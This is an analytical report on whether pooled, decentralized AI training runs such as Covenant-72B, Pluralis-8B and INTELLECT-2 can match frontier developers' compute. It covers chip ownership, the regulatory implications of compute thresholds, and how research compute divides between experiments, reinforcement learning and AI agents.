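Covenant AI released its model for anyone to use without paying its contributors. The contributors earned Bittensor's tokens instead, so their income depended on the token's price and on whoever controlled the network. In April 2026, a month after publishing its results, Covenant AI left Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of secretly controlling the network and cutting off Covenant's payments. The token lost 15% of its value within two hours.

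Steeves denied most of this. According to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), he said that he could not suspend payments and had only sold some of his own tokens, as any holder may. He did not answer the wider charge about control of the three-person group that approves network upgrades. Whichever account is right, a pooled run with many independent contributors can still depend on a few people, in this case those who ran the payment system.

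Pluralis wants to pay contributors out of what the model earns. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unextractable Protocol Models* that this is impossible if any participant can obtain the full weights, because that person could offer the same model without sharing the income. Splitting the model into stages is only a partial defense, because a participant could repeatedly leave and rejoin under new names until they had collected every stage.

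The proposed solution is to keep changing the pieces so that pieces collected at different times don't work together. Suppose one stage ends by multiplying by a matrix V and the next begins by multiplying by a matrix W. At regular intervals, the two stages agree on a random matrix T that has an inverse, replace V with V × T and W with T⁻¹ × W, and then delete T. The combined calculation is unchanged, because V × T × T⁻¹ × W = V × W. But an old copy of the first stage no longer works with a new copy of the second.

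Long and colleagues applied 10,000 of these changes to models with about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, and the models' predictions stayed practically the same. The method added 1.6% to training time. Repairing a model assembled from mismatched pieces required at least 60% as much text as training from scratch. These results are encouraging, but the models were very small. The protection also assumes that the attacker controls only a small share of the machines, and for a given share it weakens as the number of copies of each stage grows.

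Brukhman proposes in Fair Observer to pay the people who supply computing power. Under the Pluralis scheme, the code and data can be open, but the finished weights exist only inside the network, and users have to pay for access. That may well be a workable business owned by its contributors, but nobody could download the model and build on it, which is much of what people value in open-weight models. Covenant's approach keeps the weights open but leaves the contributors dependent on the token.

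### Claims of larger runs

Three other projects have announced larger models, but none has shown a completed pooled run on Covenant's scale. A week after Covenant's result drew attention, 0G Labs (2026) claimed to have trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025, using technology it developed with China Mobile. It had not released the weights, but said it was retraining the model in public and would publish everything when it finished. The original run is hard to count as evidence for pooled training, because 0G Labs describes the machines only as "distributed nodes" and doesn't identify any independent owners.

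In Macrocosmos's Orion-100B, as in Agora, each GPU held one slice of the model, which had 100 billion parameters. The company rented 48 A100 chips in five US data centers for the run, and outsiders could not take part. The run lasted about two days and covered 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of Covenant-72B's total, before Macrocosmos stopped it to save money. The chips trained at about 65% of the speed they would have reached side by side, which is evidence that splitting a model over the internet can work at this size. But at Orion's pace of about 9,000 tokens per second, matching Covenant-72B's total would have taken nearly four years, not counting pauses to synchronize.

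On Bittensor, a project called Teutonic took over from Covenant. TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live* quotes Steeves promising a model with a trillion parameters. Teutonic is a contest in which challengers try to improve the current best model, and the winner receives all the rewards until someone beats its model. Contestants don't combine their gradients, so the losers' computing power contributes nothing directly to the model.

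Teutonic has released a 10-billion-parameter model, according to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. Its next model has 110 billion parameters, but greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* describes an untrained starting point with random weights. The model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 7.3 billion parameters for each token, a tenth as many as Covenant-72B, so it would need to train on about ten times as much text to use the same compute.

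## Could independent owners gather as much compute as a frontier developer?

The pooled runs that ended in 2026 used far less compute than frontier runs. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP and Pluralis-8B about 2.6 × 10^22. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26, roughly 1,000 times as much as Covenant-72B and 19,000 times as much as Pluralis-8B. If the speculative estimate for GPT-6 Astra is right, the frontier is now at about 2,000 times Covenant-72B's total.

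The difference in speed is larger still. Covenant-72B averaged roughly 6 × 10^16 FLOP of useful training per second over about 90 days. Microsoft's Atlanta data center can perform about 3 × 10^20 FLOP per second, or 5,000 times as much. In December 2025, during the Covenant run, Epoch AI put the run's speed at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second and the difference at only 300 times. Epoch's speed figure is about 15 times the finished run's average, so it may reflect what the connected chips could do at full speed. At Covenant-72B's average speed, a run as large as Grok 4's would take about 250 years.

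The startups that organize pooled runs cannot make up the difference with their own money. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) estimated that the most prominent ones had raised about $145 million in total. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Pooled training can therefore catch up only if contributors bring a very large number of chips.

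### Epoch's forecast

Pooled runs have grown fast, but they started very small. Epoch AI's December 2025 study found that their compute had increased 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20 times a year, compared with five times a year for frontier runs. These figures imply that the 2020 runs used at most about 10^18 FLOP, which the Atlanta data center could perform in less than a hundredth of a second.

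If both rates held, pooled runs would gain on the frontier by a factor of four each year. The time needed to close a gap of size G would be:

T = ln(G) / ln(4)

A 1,000-fold gap would take five years to close, and a 2,000-fold gap would take five and a half years, which is Epoch's figure. On that longer timeline, pooled runs would catch up around the middle of 2031. But the frontier would have grown about 7,000-fold by then, so pooled runs would have to grow about 14-million-fold.

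Epoch doubts that independent owners will bring that much compute. It looked at three precedents to estimate how much a network could attract.

### How much compute could a network attract?

Independent owners could draw on the world's existing stock of AI chips, which Epoch put at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents. The largest data centers each held only about 2% of that, and many chips elsewhere may sit idle for long periods. Judging by the speed of the Atlanta site, a network of about 70,000 H100-equivalents, less than half a percent of the total, could match Grok 4's training compute in 100 days. This is the best argument for coordination, because the necessary chips clearly exist.

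Getting hold of the GPUs is harder. Rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, so an owner with spare GPUs can rent them out at a good price. A pooled project has to pay a similar price or find owners who want to help for other reasons.

Folding@home is a network of computers, donated by unpaid volunteers, that simulates how proteins move to help with drug discovery. At its peak it reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. Over 100 days, that speed would yield about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to the estimate for training GPT-4. Kryś and colleagues count about 280,000 GPUs in the network at its peak, along with 4.8 million ordinary processors that supplied about 6% of the speed. They warn that protein simulation and AI training use chips very differently, so the same machines would probably not train a model at that speed.

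Bitcoin miners have invested heavily in hardware because the network pays them. Epoch valued their equipment at about $30 billion, based on the size of the network and the cost of adding to it. The same sum would buy an AI data center of about one gigawatt, which could train a model with about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, six times the compute used to train Grok 4. Mining machines cannot train language models, so this is evidence only of how much investment a network that pays its participants can attract.

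Long drew a much more optimistic lesson from Bitcoin because he compared electricity instead of money. But Epoch's assumptions imply that mining equipment costs about $2 billion per gigawatt, while the servers and buildings in its 10-gigawatt AI design cost about $24 billion per gigawatt. A network with Bitcoin's budget could therefore buy a little over one gigawatt of AI hardware, compared with the 17 gigawatts that miners drew. Long's comparison holds only if contributors would invest more than ten times as much per watt as miners do.

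### The cost of having many copies

Pooled compute is also worth less than the same compute in one place, because averaging many separately trained copies of a model cancels part of what each one learned. Epoch reads the published results on DiLoCo as showing that going from one copy to eight is equivalent to cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, the penalty for M copies is:

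penalty = 1.5^(log₈ M)

For 10,000 copies, log₈ M is 4.43 and the penalty is about sixfold. For the 17 servers that Covenant-72B used on average, the penalty is about 1.7-fold. Epoch calls the sixfold figure naive, and it is a long extrapolation from tests with eight copies. Newer averaging methods may reduce the penalty. Splitting the model into stages, as Pluralis does, also means that 10,000 machines would hold far fewer than 10,000 copies.

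A sixfold penalty would add about 1.3 years to the catch-up time if both growth rates held. It also makes the precedents look less impressive:

| Precedent | Training run it could support (FLOP) | Equivalent after a sixfold penalty | Compared with Grok 4, after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding@home at its peak, for 100 days | 2 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^24 | Less than a hundredth |
| One percent of the world's AI chips in 2025, for 100 days | About 10^27 | About 1.7 × 10^26 | About a third |
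| A network with Bitcoin's investment | 3 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^26 | About equal |

Epoch concluded from Folding@home and Bitcoin that pooled networks could become 30 to 3,000 times faster and, with longer runs, train models with 50 to 5,000 times more compute than in 2025. It wrote that this could sustain the current growth rate for three to six years, but by its own numbers that seems too long. At 20-fold growth a year, a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8. If frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would by then be more than ten times as large as the biggest run a network of Bitcoin's size could support.

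The limit on pooled compute could rise, because chips get cheaper and a network that pays contributors could grow larger than Bitcoin. Epoch also expects better methods and hardware to keep pooled runs from falling too far behind frontier runs, and thinks pooled runs could produce larger open-weight models than would otherwise exist.

### Did the 2026 runs keep to the trend?

Independent owners have not gathered as much compute as a frontier developer. INTELLECT-1, published in December 2024, used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, and Covenant-72B used eight times as much 15 months later. Compute therefore grew about 5.3 times a year between the two runs, hardly faster than at the frontier. If it had grown 20 times a year, the later run would have used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

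Covenant-72B may not have set a compute record for pooled training runs. Epoch had estimated that earlier ones used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP. But the parameters and tokens that Lidin and colleagues list for Consilience, the largest of them, give about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, which would mean Covenant-72B used 1.7 times as much.

As of December 2026, Covenant-72B still appears to be the largest pooled training run completed. If so, the record has grown by a factor of only about 2.8 a year since INTELLECT-1, close to the 2.6-fold growth in the world's AI compute over the latest year in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That would mean the gap with the frontier has stopped closing. The frontier may have slowed too, since the training compute estimate for GPT-6 Astra is only about twice that for Grok 4, a little over a year earlier. With so few pooled projects, one big run could put the record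 back on its old trend.

Pluralis' training runs grew quickly and then shrank. According to Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, its first public run, in September 2025, trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on 36.6 billion tokens, or about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP. Eight months later, Pluralis-8B used 16 times as much compute. In September 2026 the company trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 62.4 billion tokens, using less than a fifth of Pluralis-8B's compute. Pluralis describes that run as a test of a new design, so its size is weak evidence of how much compute the company could have gathered.

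The total size of a run also overstates how much compute outsiders contributed. A snapshot of the Pluralis dashboard during the Pluralis-8B run shows outside contributors supplying 8% of the computing power and the company's own machines supplying the rest. The snapshot is probably from early in the run, because the loss was still far above its final value. Over the whole run, the company's share may have been closer to half.

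An independent project can get more compute from one rich donor than any pool has gathered. In September 2026, Open Athena announced a training run on chips donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori (*Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched*, 2026). The model is a mixture of experts with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token, and Open Athena planned to train it on 18 trillion tokens by December 1. That would take about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is five times the compute used to train Covenant-72B and 1/200 of that used for Grok 4.

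Marin has most of the openness that people value in pooled training. It publishes its code, experiments and training logs, and anyone can follow the run live. But it depends on a single gift, and other independent groups can't count on receiving a similar one.

### Are pooled runs closing the gap more cheaply?

Brukhman divides Epoch's growth figure of 20 for pooled training by its 5 for data centers to conclude in Fair Observer that pooled training is closing the gap four times as fast as data centers are growing. Pooled runs fell well short of that rate in 2026, so Brukhman has no good reason to assume the gap will eventually close.

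The two 2026 runs don't support his further claim that pooled training has proved cheaper per run than training in a conventional data center. Avraham and colleagues measured 63% efficiency for Pluralis-8B, so it needed about 1.6 times as much chip capacity as a cluster would for the same work.

At Cruz's rental price of about $50 an hour per server, Covenant-72B's average of 24.4 active servers would have cost roughly $2.6 million over 90 days. The 16.9 servers whose work counted would have cost roughly $1.7 million in one data center. If the rejected participants were really training, the pool paid about 50% more than a single renter would have.

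Pooled training could still be cheaper if contributors used machines they already owned that would otherwise sit idle. They would pay for little more than electricity and avoid most of the maintenance and cooling, which Brukhman puts at half of a data center's cost. If he is right, a pool as efficient as Agora would cost about 20% less than a data center, assuming the chips cost the same. But buildings account for only about 37% of construction costs in Epoch's 10-gigawatt design, and at that share the saving would disappear.

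The 2026 runs probably didn't get much of this benefit, because many of their contributors were probably renting their hardware. Paying contributors in cryptocurrency tokens can make a run cheap for the organizer, but the contributors still pay for the hardware.

### How large the biggest sites are

Companies are adding capacity at a scale that pools have not approached. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates the power available to each site's computing equipment, excluding cooling. xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis was the largest in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. By November, the site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had passed it with about 1,037 megawatts. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. About four-fifths of Epoch's estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order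 of the top two could easily be wrong.

Clusters can also rank differently by power than by computing capacity, because some chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would reach about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, compared with 820,000 for New Carlisle in June. Colossus 2 contains 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and 440,000 of the newer GB300, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*. Covenant-72B's accepted participants together had about 135 data-center chips of a similar generation on average, so Colossus 2 has roughly 4,000 times as many.

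A company may split a site's chips among many jobs or customers, so the site's size is an upper limit on the compute it contributes to any one model.

Epoch finds that the record for computing power at a single site has grown about 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. The site with the most planned power in its dataset, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. The equipment in one site of that size would cost more than all the mining equipment in the Bitcoin network.

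### Who owns and who uses the world's AI chips

The frontier developers use less of the world's AI compute than many people assume. Epoch estimates that the five with the most compute together used under half of it at the end of 2025. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were already running. The estimates for individual developers are tentative:

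| Developer | Compute at the end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | Amazon, Google |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | xAI |
| Google DeepMind | Probably under half of Google's 4 million in operation | Google |
| Meta's frontier lab | Less than the 2.3 million Meta owned | Meta |

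Most of the remaining chips are already in use, and most do not belong to independent owners. Companies use them to choose the ads and posts that people see, to run open-weight models for customers, and to build AI for images, biology and robotics. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A pooled project would therefore have to draw mainly on the other 29%, much of which belongs to companies such as CoreWeave and xAI.

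Frontier developers' share of the world's compute is also rising. OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. In Epoch's illustration, if OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% of the total and kept growing at those relative rates, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

The leading developers could not keep quadrupling their compute every year for long. Once they had most of the chips, their compute could grow only as fast as manufacturers made new ones. Epoch calculates that continuing to quadruple it would then require world spending on AI chips and data centers to more than double each year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. A slowdown at the frontier would make it easier for pooled runs to catch up, but the same shortage of chips would leave fewer for independent owners to contribute.

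Compute ownership differs from compute use partly because developers rent from each other. Anthropic rents chips from Google, whose models compete with its own. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. That is about half of Epoch's estimate of what the entire Bitcoin network's equipment is worth. Meta has signed rental deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, although it owns more chips than OpenAI rents.

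A developer can therefore train a frontier model without building or owning a giant cluster, but it needs enough money to rent one and enough control to keep the chips on one job for months. Owners can cooperate through the rental market without running anything jointly, and pooled projects compete with that market for the same chips.

### Why regulators care

Some governments regulate AI models partly by how much compute developers used to train them, and many proposals for monitoring AI assume that large training runs happen in a few big data centers. Regulators find training easier to oversee than use. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. The paper is about how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI development. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worries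 that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

According to Barnett, limits on training compute work only if advanced models need large clusters that governments can monitor, and if models trained with less compute than the limit are not dangerous. Pooled training could undermine the first condition. Better training methods could undermine both, because they reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. Governments would then have to lower the limit and monitor smaller clusters, which would cost more and intrude on more people. Barnett thinks the spread of distributed training would be difficult to reverse, and progress in training methods almost impossible.

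Kryś and colleagues argue that policymakers should distinguish one company's training across several sites from training by a community. Regulators can still hold a company responsible and order it to stop. A truly decentralized run might have nobody they could hold responsible, and powerful models could spread to more people. The 2026 runs did have known organizers, Covenant AI and Pluralis, and Pluralis controlled who could join.

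These researchers also expect the largest companies to keep leading, partly because those companies can adopt any method that helps pooled projects. They think governments may not need to intervene if pooled models stay far behind the frontier and defenses against misuse improve. They also think pooled training could counterbalance a few powerful companies and make it possible to train on private data without its owners handing it over.

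The compute gap matters because rules that rely on monitoring large data centers can only cover models too big for a pool to train, as Epoch AI points out. In 2026 such rules miss very few models of concern. The pooled run Covenant-72B used about a fortieth as much compute as GPT-4, which is three years older. If a network as large as Folding@home could train at its full speed, pooled runs would reach roughly GPT-4's scale.

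Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told Transformer that fears about distributed training were overstated. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that only around a dozen companies own data centers that could supply enough compute for a frontier model, even across several sites. Governments could track a group that small. The article adds that reinforcement learning might change this, because the chips need to exchange updates less often than in pretraining.

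## Do reinforcement learning and research experiments also need large clusters?

Estimates of training compute, such as the 10^27 FLOP suggested for GPT-6 Astra, usually cover only the final training run of a released model. Before that run, developers use a great deal of compute to test ideas at various scales, generate artificial training data and train models they never release. These are mostly separate jobs, so a company can spread them over several clusters. Whether a smaller developer could do the same work depends on how large each job has to be.

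### How developers divide their compute

OpenAI's spending in 2024 is the best documented. Epoch AI reconstructed it from press reports about figures that OpenAI had shown to investors:

| Use of compute in 2024 | Estimated spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Other research and development | $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Inference | $1.8 billion | 26% |

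GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of the $0.5 billion. Epoch assumed that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, and the middle of those ranges gives about $400 million. The figure for other research is less certain because the investor documents included a projection for the last quarter, and Epoch had to guess how many years OpenAI had spread its research costs over.

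Two much smaller Chinese companies show a similar pattern. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the documents that MiniMax and Z.ai published before listing their shares in Hong Kong. They estimated the cost of each company's released models with this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

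Final training runs accounted for 12.3% of research compute spending at Z.ai, 22.6% at MiniMax and 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's share depends on a rough guess about its video generator, Hailuo 02, and falls to about 12% without it. The cost of a run depends on utilization, the fraction of a chip's peak speed that training achieves. On Nvidia's H800 chips at 25% utilization and $2 an hour per chip, a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $2.2 million. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

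Serving users has since taken a larger share. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's cloud bill that year at $16.3 billion, so each half would be about $8 billion. Research spending rose by about 60% in a year, while inference spending rose more than fourfold. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, mostly on research and training. Epoch has estimated only the totals for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

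These budgets make the leaders' advantage larger than a comparison of final runs suggests. If OpenAI's 2024 proportions still hold, a pooled project that matched Astra's final run would have matched only about a tenth of the research spending behind it. Epoch calculates that a developer with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. But this split is also encouraging for smaller developers, because the work funded by the other nine-tenths doesn't have to run on one giant cluster.

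### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread out

Reinforcement learning repeats four steps:

1. Machines with a copy of the model write several answers to each of many problems.
2. A program scores the answers, for example by running the code that the model wrote.
3. Another set of chips, the trainer, adjusts the model to make the better answers in each group more likely and the worse ones less likely.
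4. The trainer sends the new weights back to the machines that write the answers.

Only the trainer has to calculate gradients and combine them across chips. The machines that write answers don't need to exchange anything with one another. They download the weights and upload text, which is far smaller. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) used 4,096 answers in each round of training. If every answer were 10,000 tokens long, a round's answers would total less than 200 megabytes, while the weights of their 32-billion-parameter model took up 62 gigabytes.

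Sending those weights over the internet took 14 minutes on average. In a synchronous system, the machines would sit idle during the transfer. In an asynchronous one, they keep writing answers with the copy they already have, so the trainer learns from answers that are a step or more out of date. This does little harm because an answer from a slightly older version still shows what works and what fails. A stale gradient is riskier because it was computed for parameters that have since changed.

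Jaghouar and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned as well from answers up to four steps old as it did in a synchronous run. In the main run, the answers were two or more steps old. The trainer took about 22 minutes per round and rarely had to wait, because contributors wrote the answers for the next round while it worked.

A much larger model would be harder to train this way. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 take up about 1.3 terabytes, and sending them at the speed INTELLECT-2 reached would take five hours. If rounds still lasted 22 minutes, the answers would be about 14 steps old, far beyond the range the team tested. The organizer would have to compress the weights or lengthen the rounds.

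### INTELLECT-2 and INTELLECT-3

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 in the spring of 2025, starting from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained. The training used 285,000 math and coding problems. Anyone could contribute a machine to write answers, while Prime Intellect ran the trainer on its own trusted cluster. Epoch AI counts more than 800 contributed machines. The acknowledgements name only 18 contributors, so a few owners may have supplied many of those machines, though the list may be incomplete.

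The contributed machines used four to four and a half times as much compute as the trainer, or about 80% of the total, partly because many answers were useless for training. The trainer scores each answer against the average of its group, so it learns nothing from a group of 16 answers to a problem if all are right or all are wrong. The system discarded these groups and requested more. As the problems get harder, fewer groups are useful, and the machines that write answers have to do even more of the work.

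Work done by strangers is also easier to check in this setup than in pretraining. A contributor might save money by running a smaller model, choosing easy problems or stopping answers early. Prime Intellect's software therefore assigned the problems and recorded a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations every 32 tokens. A trusted machine could recompute these fingerprints up to 100 times faster than the contributor had generated the text, because a model can process a finished answer in one pass but has to generate it one token at a time. Recording the fingerprints slowed contributors by only about 1%. A contributor whose file failed the checks lost money and had to leave the pool.

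The hardware requirement was also lower than for Covenant-72B, which needed eight data-center chips per participant. Jaghouar and colleagues say that consumer GPUs can generate the answers, although a contributor would need several because the model's 62 gigabytes of weights would not fit on one.

The logistics worked, but the model improved only slightly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

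| Test | QwQ-32B (starting model) | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 (competition math) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

AIME has only 30 questions a year, so the gain of 2.2 percentage points on the 2024 exam is less than one question. The starting model, QwQ-32B, had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning, which left less to gain. The team did not train the same model on a single cluster for comparison, so nobody knows how much the gain was limited by the starting model and how much by the method.

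Prime Intellect trained the successor, INTELLECT-3, in one place. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for each token. Prime Intellect started from a model by Z.ai and used up to 512 Nvidia H200 chips for the reinforcement learning. INTELLECT-3 scored 88.0% on AIME 2025 and beat Z.ai's own finished version of the same starting model by 8% on LiveCodeBench.

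INTELLECT-3 still supports the idea that the work divides naturally. The team ran the trainer and the answer-writing machines on separate GPUs. When each answer-writing server worked independently, output grew in proportion to the number of servers, which is what a pooled project would need. But one way of sharing the trainer's calculations overloaded even the cluster's fast internal network, and the team had to replace that method.

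Harder tasks may be difficult to run on strangers' computers. INTELLECT-2's contributors ran the model's code on their own machines, which was safe enough for short programming puzzles. Jaghouar and colleagues warned that tasks requiring access to files would need stronger isolation, and Prime Intellect built secure environments for INTELLECT-3. In December 2025, Epoch AI still considered INTELLECT-2 the largest pooled reinforcement learning run, but expected INTELLECT-3's success to lead to bigger ones.

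Both models also depended on expensive pretraining by another company. Reinforcement learning with 512 chips can substantially improve a good open-weight model, but someone has to pretrain that model first.

Even at a frontier company, reinforcement learning consists of many jobs running at once. In August 2026, OpenAI moved work on Astra-class models into more secure environments. Within a week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning fell by 59% for those models and rose by 17% for other models, offsetting about 85% of the decline, according to OpenAI's September report on AI agents, *Research acceleration* (2026). Those percentages imply that before the move, the other models were using about three times as much reinforcement learning compute as the Astra class. OpenAI had restricted Astra after a security incident in July, so Astra's usual share may be higher.

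### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

A developer with few chips might compensate with more or better researchers, who could design experiments more carefully and waste fewer of them. But if every idea eventually needs an expensive test, extra researchers will mostly wait for chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure which is true. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do AI research could rapidly improve themselves without more hardware. They describe a company's research effort with a standard formula from economics:

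F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

K is research compute, L is labor, γ is the weight given to compute, and σ measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, compute and labor are substitutes, and enough researchers can make up for a fixed number of chips. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed number of chips eventually limits progress.

Suppose the two inputs have equal weight and both start at 1. If labor grows 100-fold, research effort grows about 30-fold when σ is 2, but doesn't quite double when σ is 0.5. With σ at 0.5, no amount of labor would take research effort past 2.

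To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how labs responded to prices. A company that minimizes its costs will choose its inputs so that:

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

Here w is the wage and r is the price of compute. The data are 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the labs used far more compute per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes.

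They then counted experiments instead of FLOP, because testing an idea on a frontier model takes more compute as those models grow. The number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run is:

E = x × K / K_train

K_train is the compute the lab uses to train its models. x reflects how well small experiments predict large ones, so if a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, x is 1,000. With E in place of K, the estimate of σ drops to −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

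The two versions give different results because compute got cheaper while experiments got more expensive. If the price of a FLOP halves while the frontier training run grows tenfold, an experiment at frontier size costs five times as much. In the version with raw compute, labs appear to have bought more compute as its price fell. In the version with experiments, they kept paying for experiments as their price rose, even relative to wages, instead of replacing them with people.

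Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data and methods:

| Estimate of σ | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Price changes predicted from local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

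They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but calculating compute prices differently puts the raw-compute estimate below 1, which indicates complements. The estimate for 2020 onward is also too imprecise to rule out 1.

The larger weakness is that Whitfill and Wu had almost no data on research compute. Based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that every lab used a third as much compute for research as for training every year. Under that assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, so the second version has no real data on what it is meant to measure. They acknowledge that this could make its estimate badly wrong. Denain and Wu's later figures suggest that OpenAI's other research cost about nine times as much as its final runs in 2024. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed the same, but nobody knows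 whether it did.

The same assumption weakens an argument against the raw-compute version. Whitfill and Wu note that adding training compute to the calculation should not change σ if that version were right, yet it changes σ enormously. But they assume research compute is a third of training compute, so the same numbers appear on both sides of the equation and a large change is unsurprising. Their paper explains the disagreement clearly but is weak evidence for either answer.

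### Which methods need testing near full size?

The argument that research needs big clusters depends largely on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. If they predict them well, researchers with modest clusters can find improvements that work at the frontier; otherwise, only the owners of the largest clusters can tell which ideas are worth using.

Some results from small runs do carry over to larger ones. Hoffmann and colleagues' advice on dividing a compute budget held for Chinchilla, which was about 200 times larger than the runs they based it on.

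Reinforcement learning has been less predictable. In Jaghouar and colleagues' tests, smaller models trained stably, but both 32-billion-parameter models became increasingly unstable, and the team had to find new ways to keep training from collapsing. Models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters had also learned to keep their reasoning to a requested length, but the 32-billion-parameter model learned this much more slowly and never did it reliably. These problems appeared at only a few times the size of the smaller models, and frontier models are far larger than any of those tested.

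Developers pay for large experiments because a failed test costs less than a failed final run. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said a company needs to be sure its methods are right before it commits to a big run, according to Transformer. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thinks xAI tried to get around this with Grok 4 by spending more on compute. "Algorithms are hard, and money is costly, but easy," he told Transformer. Grok 4 was still not clearly better than smaller rivals.

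Even small frontier experiments are large for independent developers. A test at a thousandth of Astra's estimated compute would take 10^24 FLOP, twice as much as training Covenant-72B took. Independent developers can still study the many useful problems that show up in small models, but they would usually need help from a company with a frontier-sized cluster to check that a solution works at frontier size.

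### AI agents as researchers

AI agents add research labor without adding people, but they need chips to run. By mid-August 2026, agents across OpenAI's research organization were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a follow-up to the September report, reported that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices, up 62% from September. The top tenth of researchers by usage each used at least $23,000 worth a day.

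At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, $2,400 would rent about 33 to 50 H100s for a day. OpenAI's own cost is probably lower, since list prices normally include a profit. The agents don't need one large cluster, because each can run on a different server, as ordinary customers' requests do.

OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. This is the most direct evidence that AI labor can replace some compute, because people who run experiments said they would trade one for the other. But the question was hypothetical and covered only three months, and giving up 30% of compute for that long is very different from going years without compute growth.

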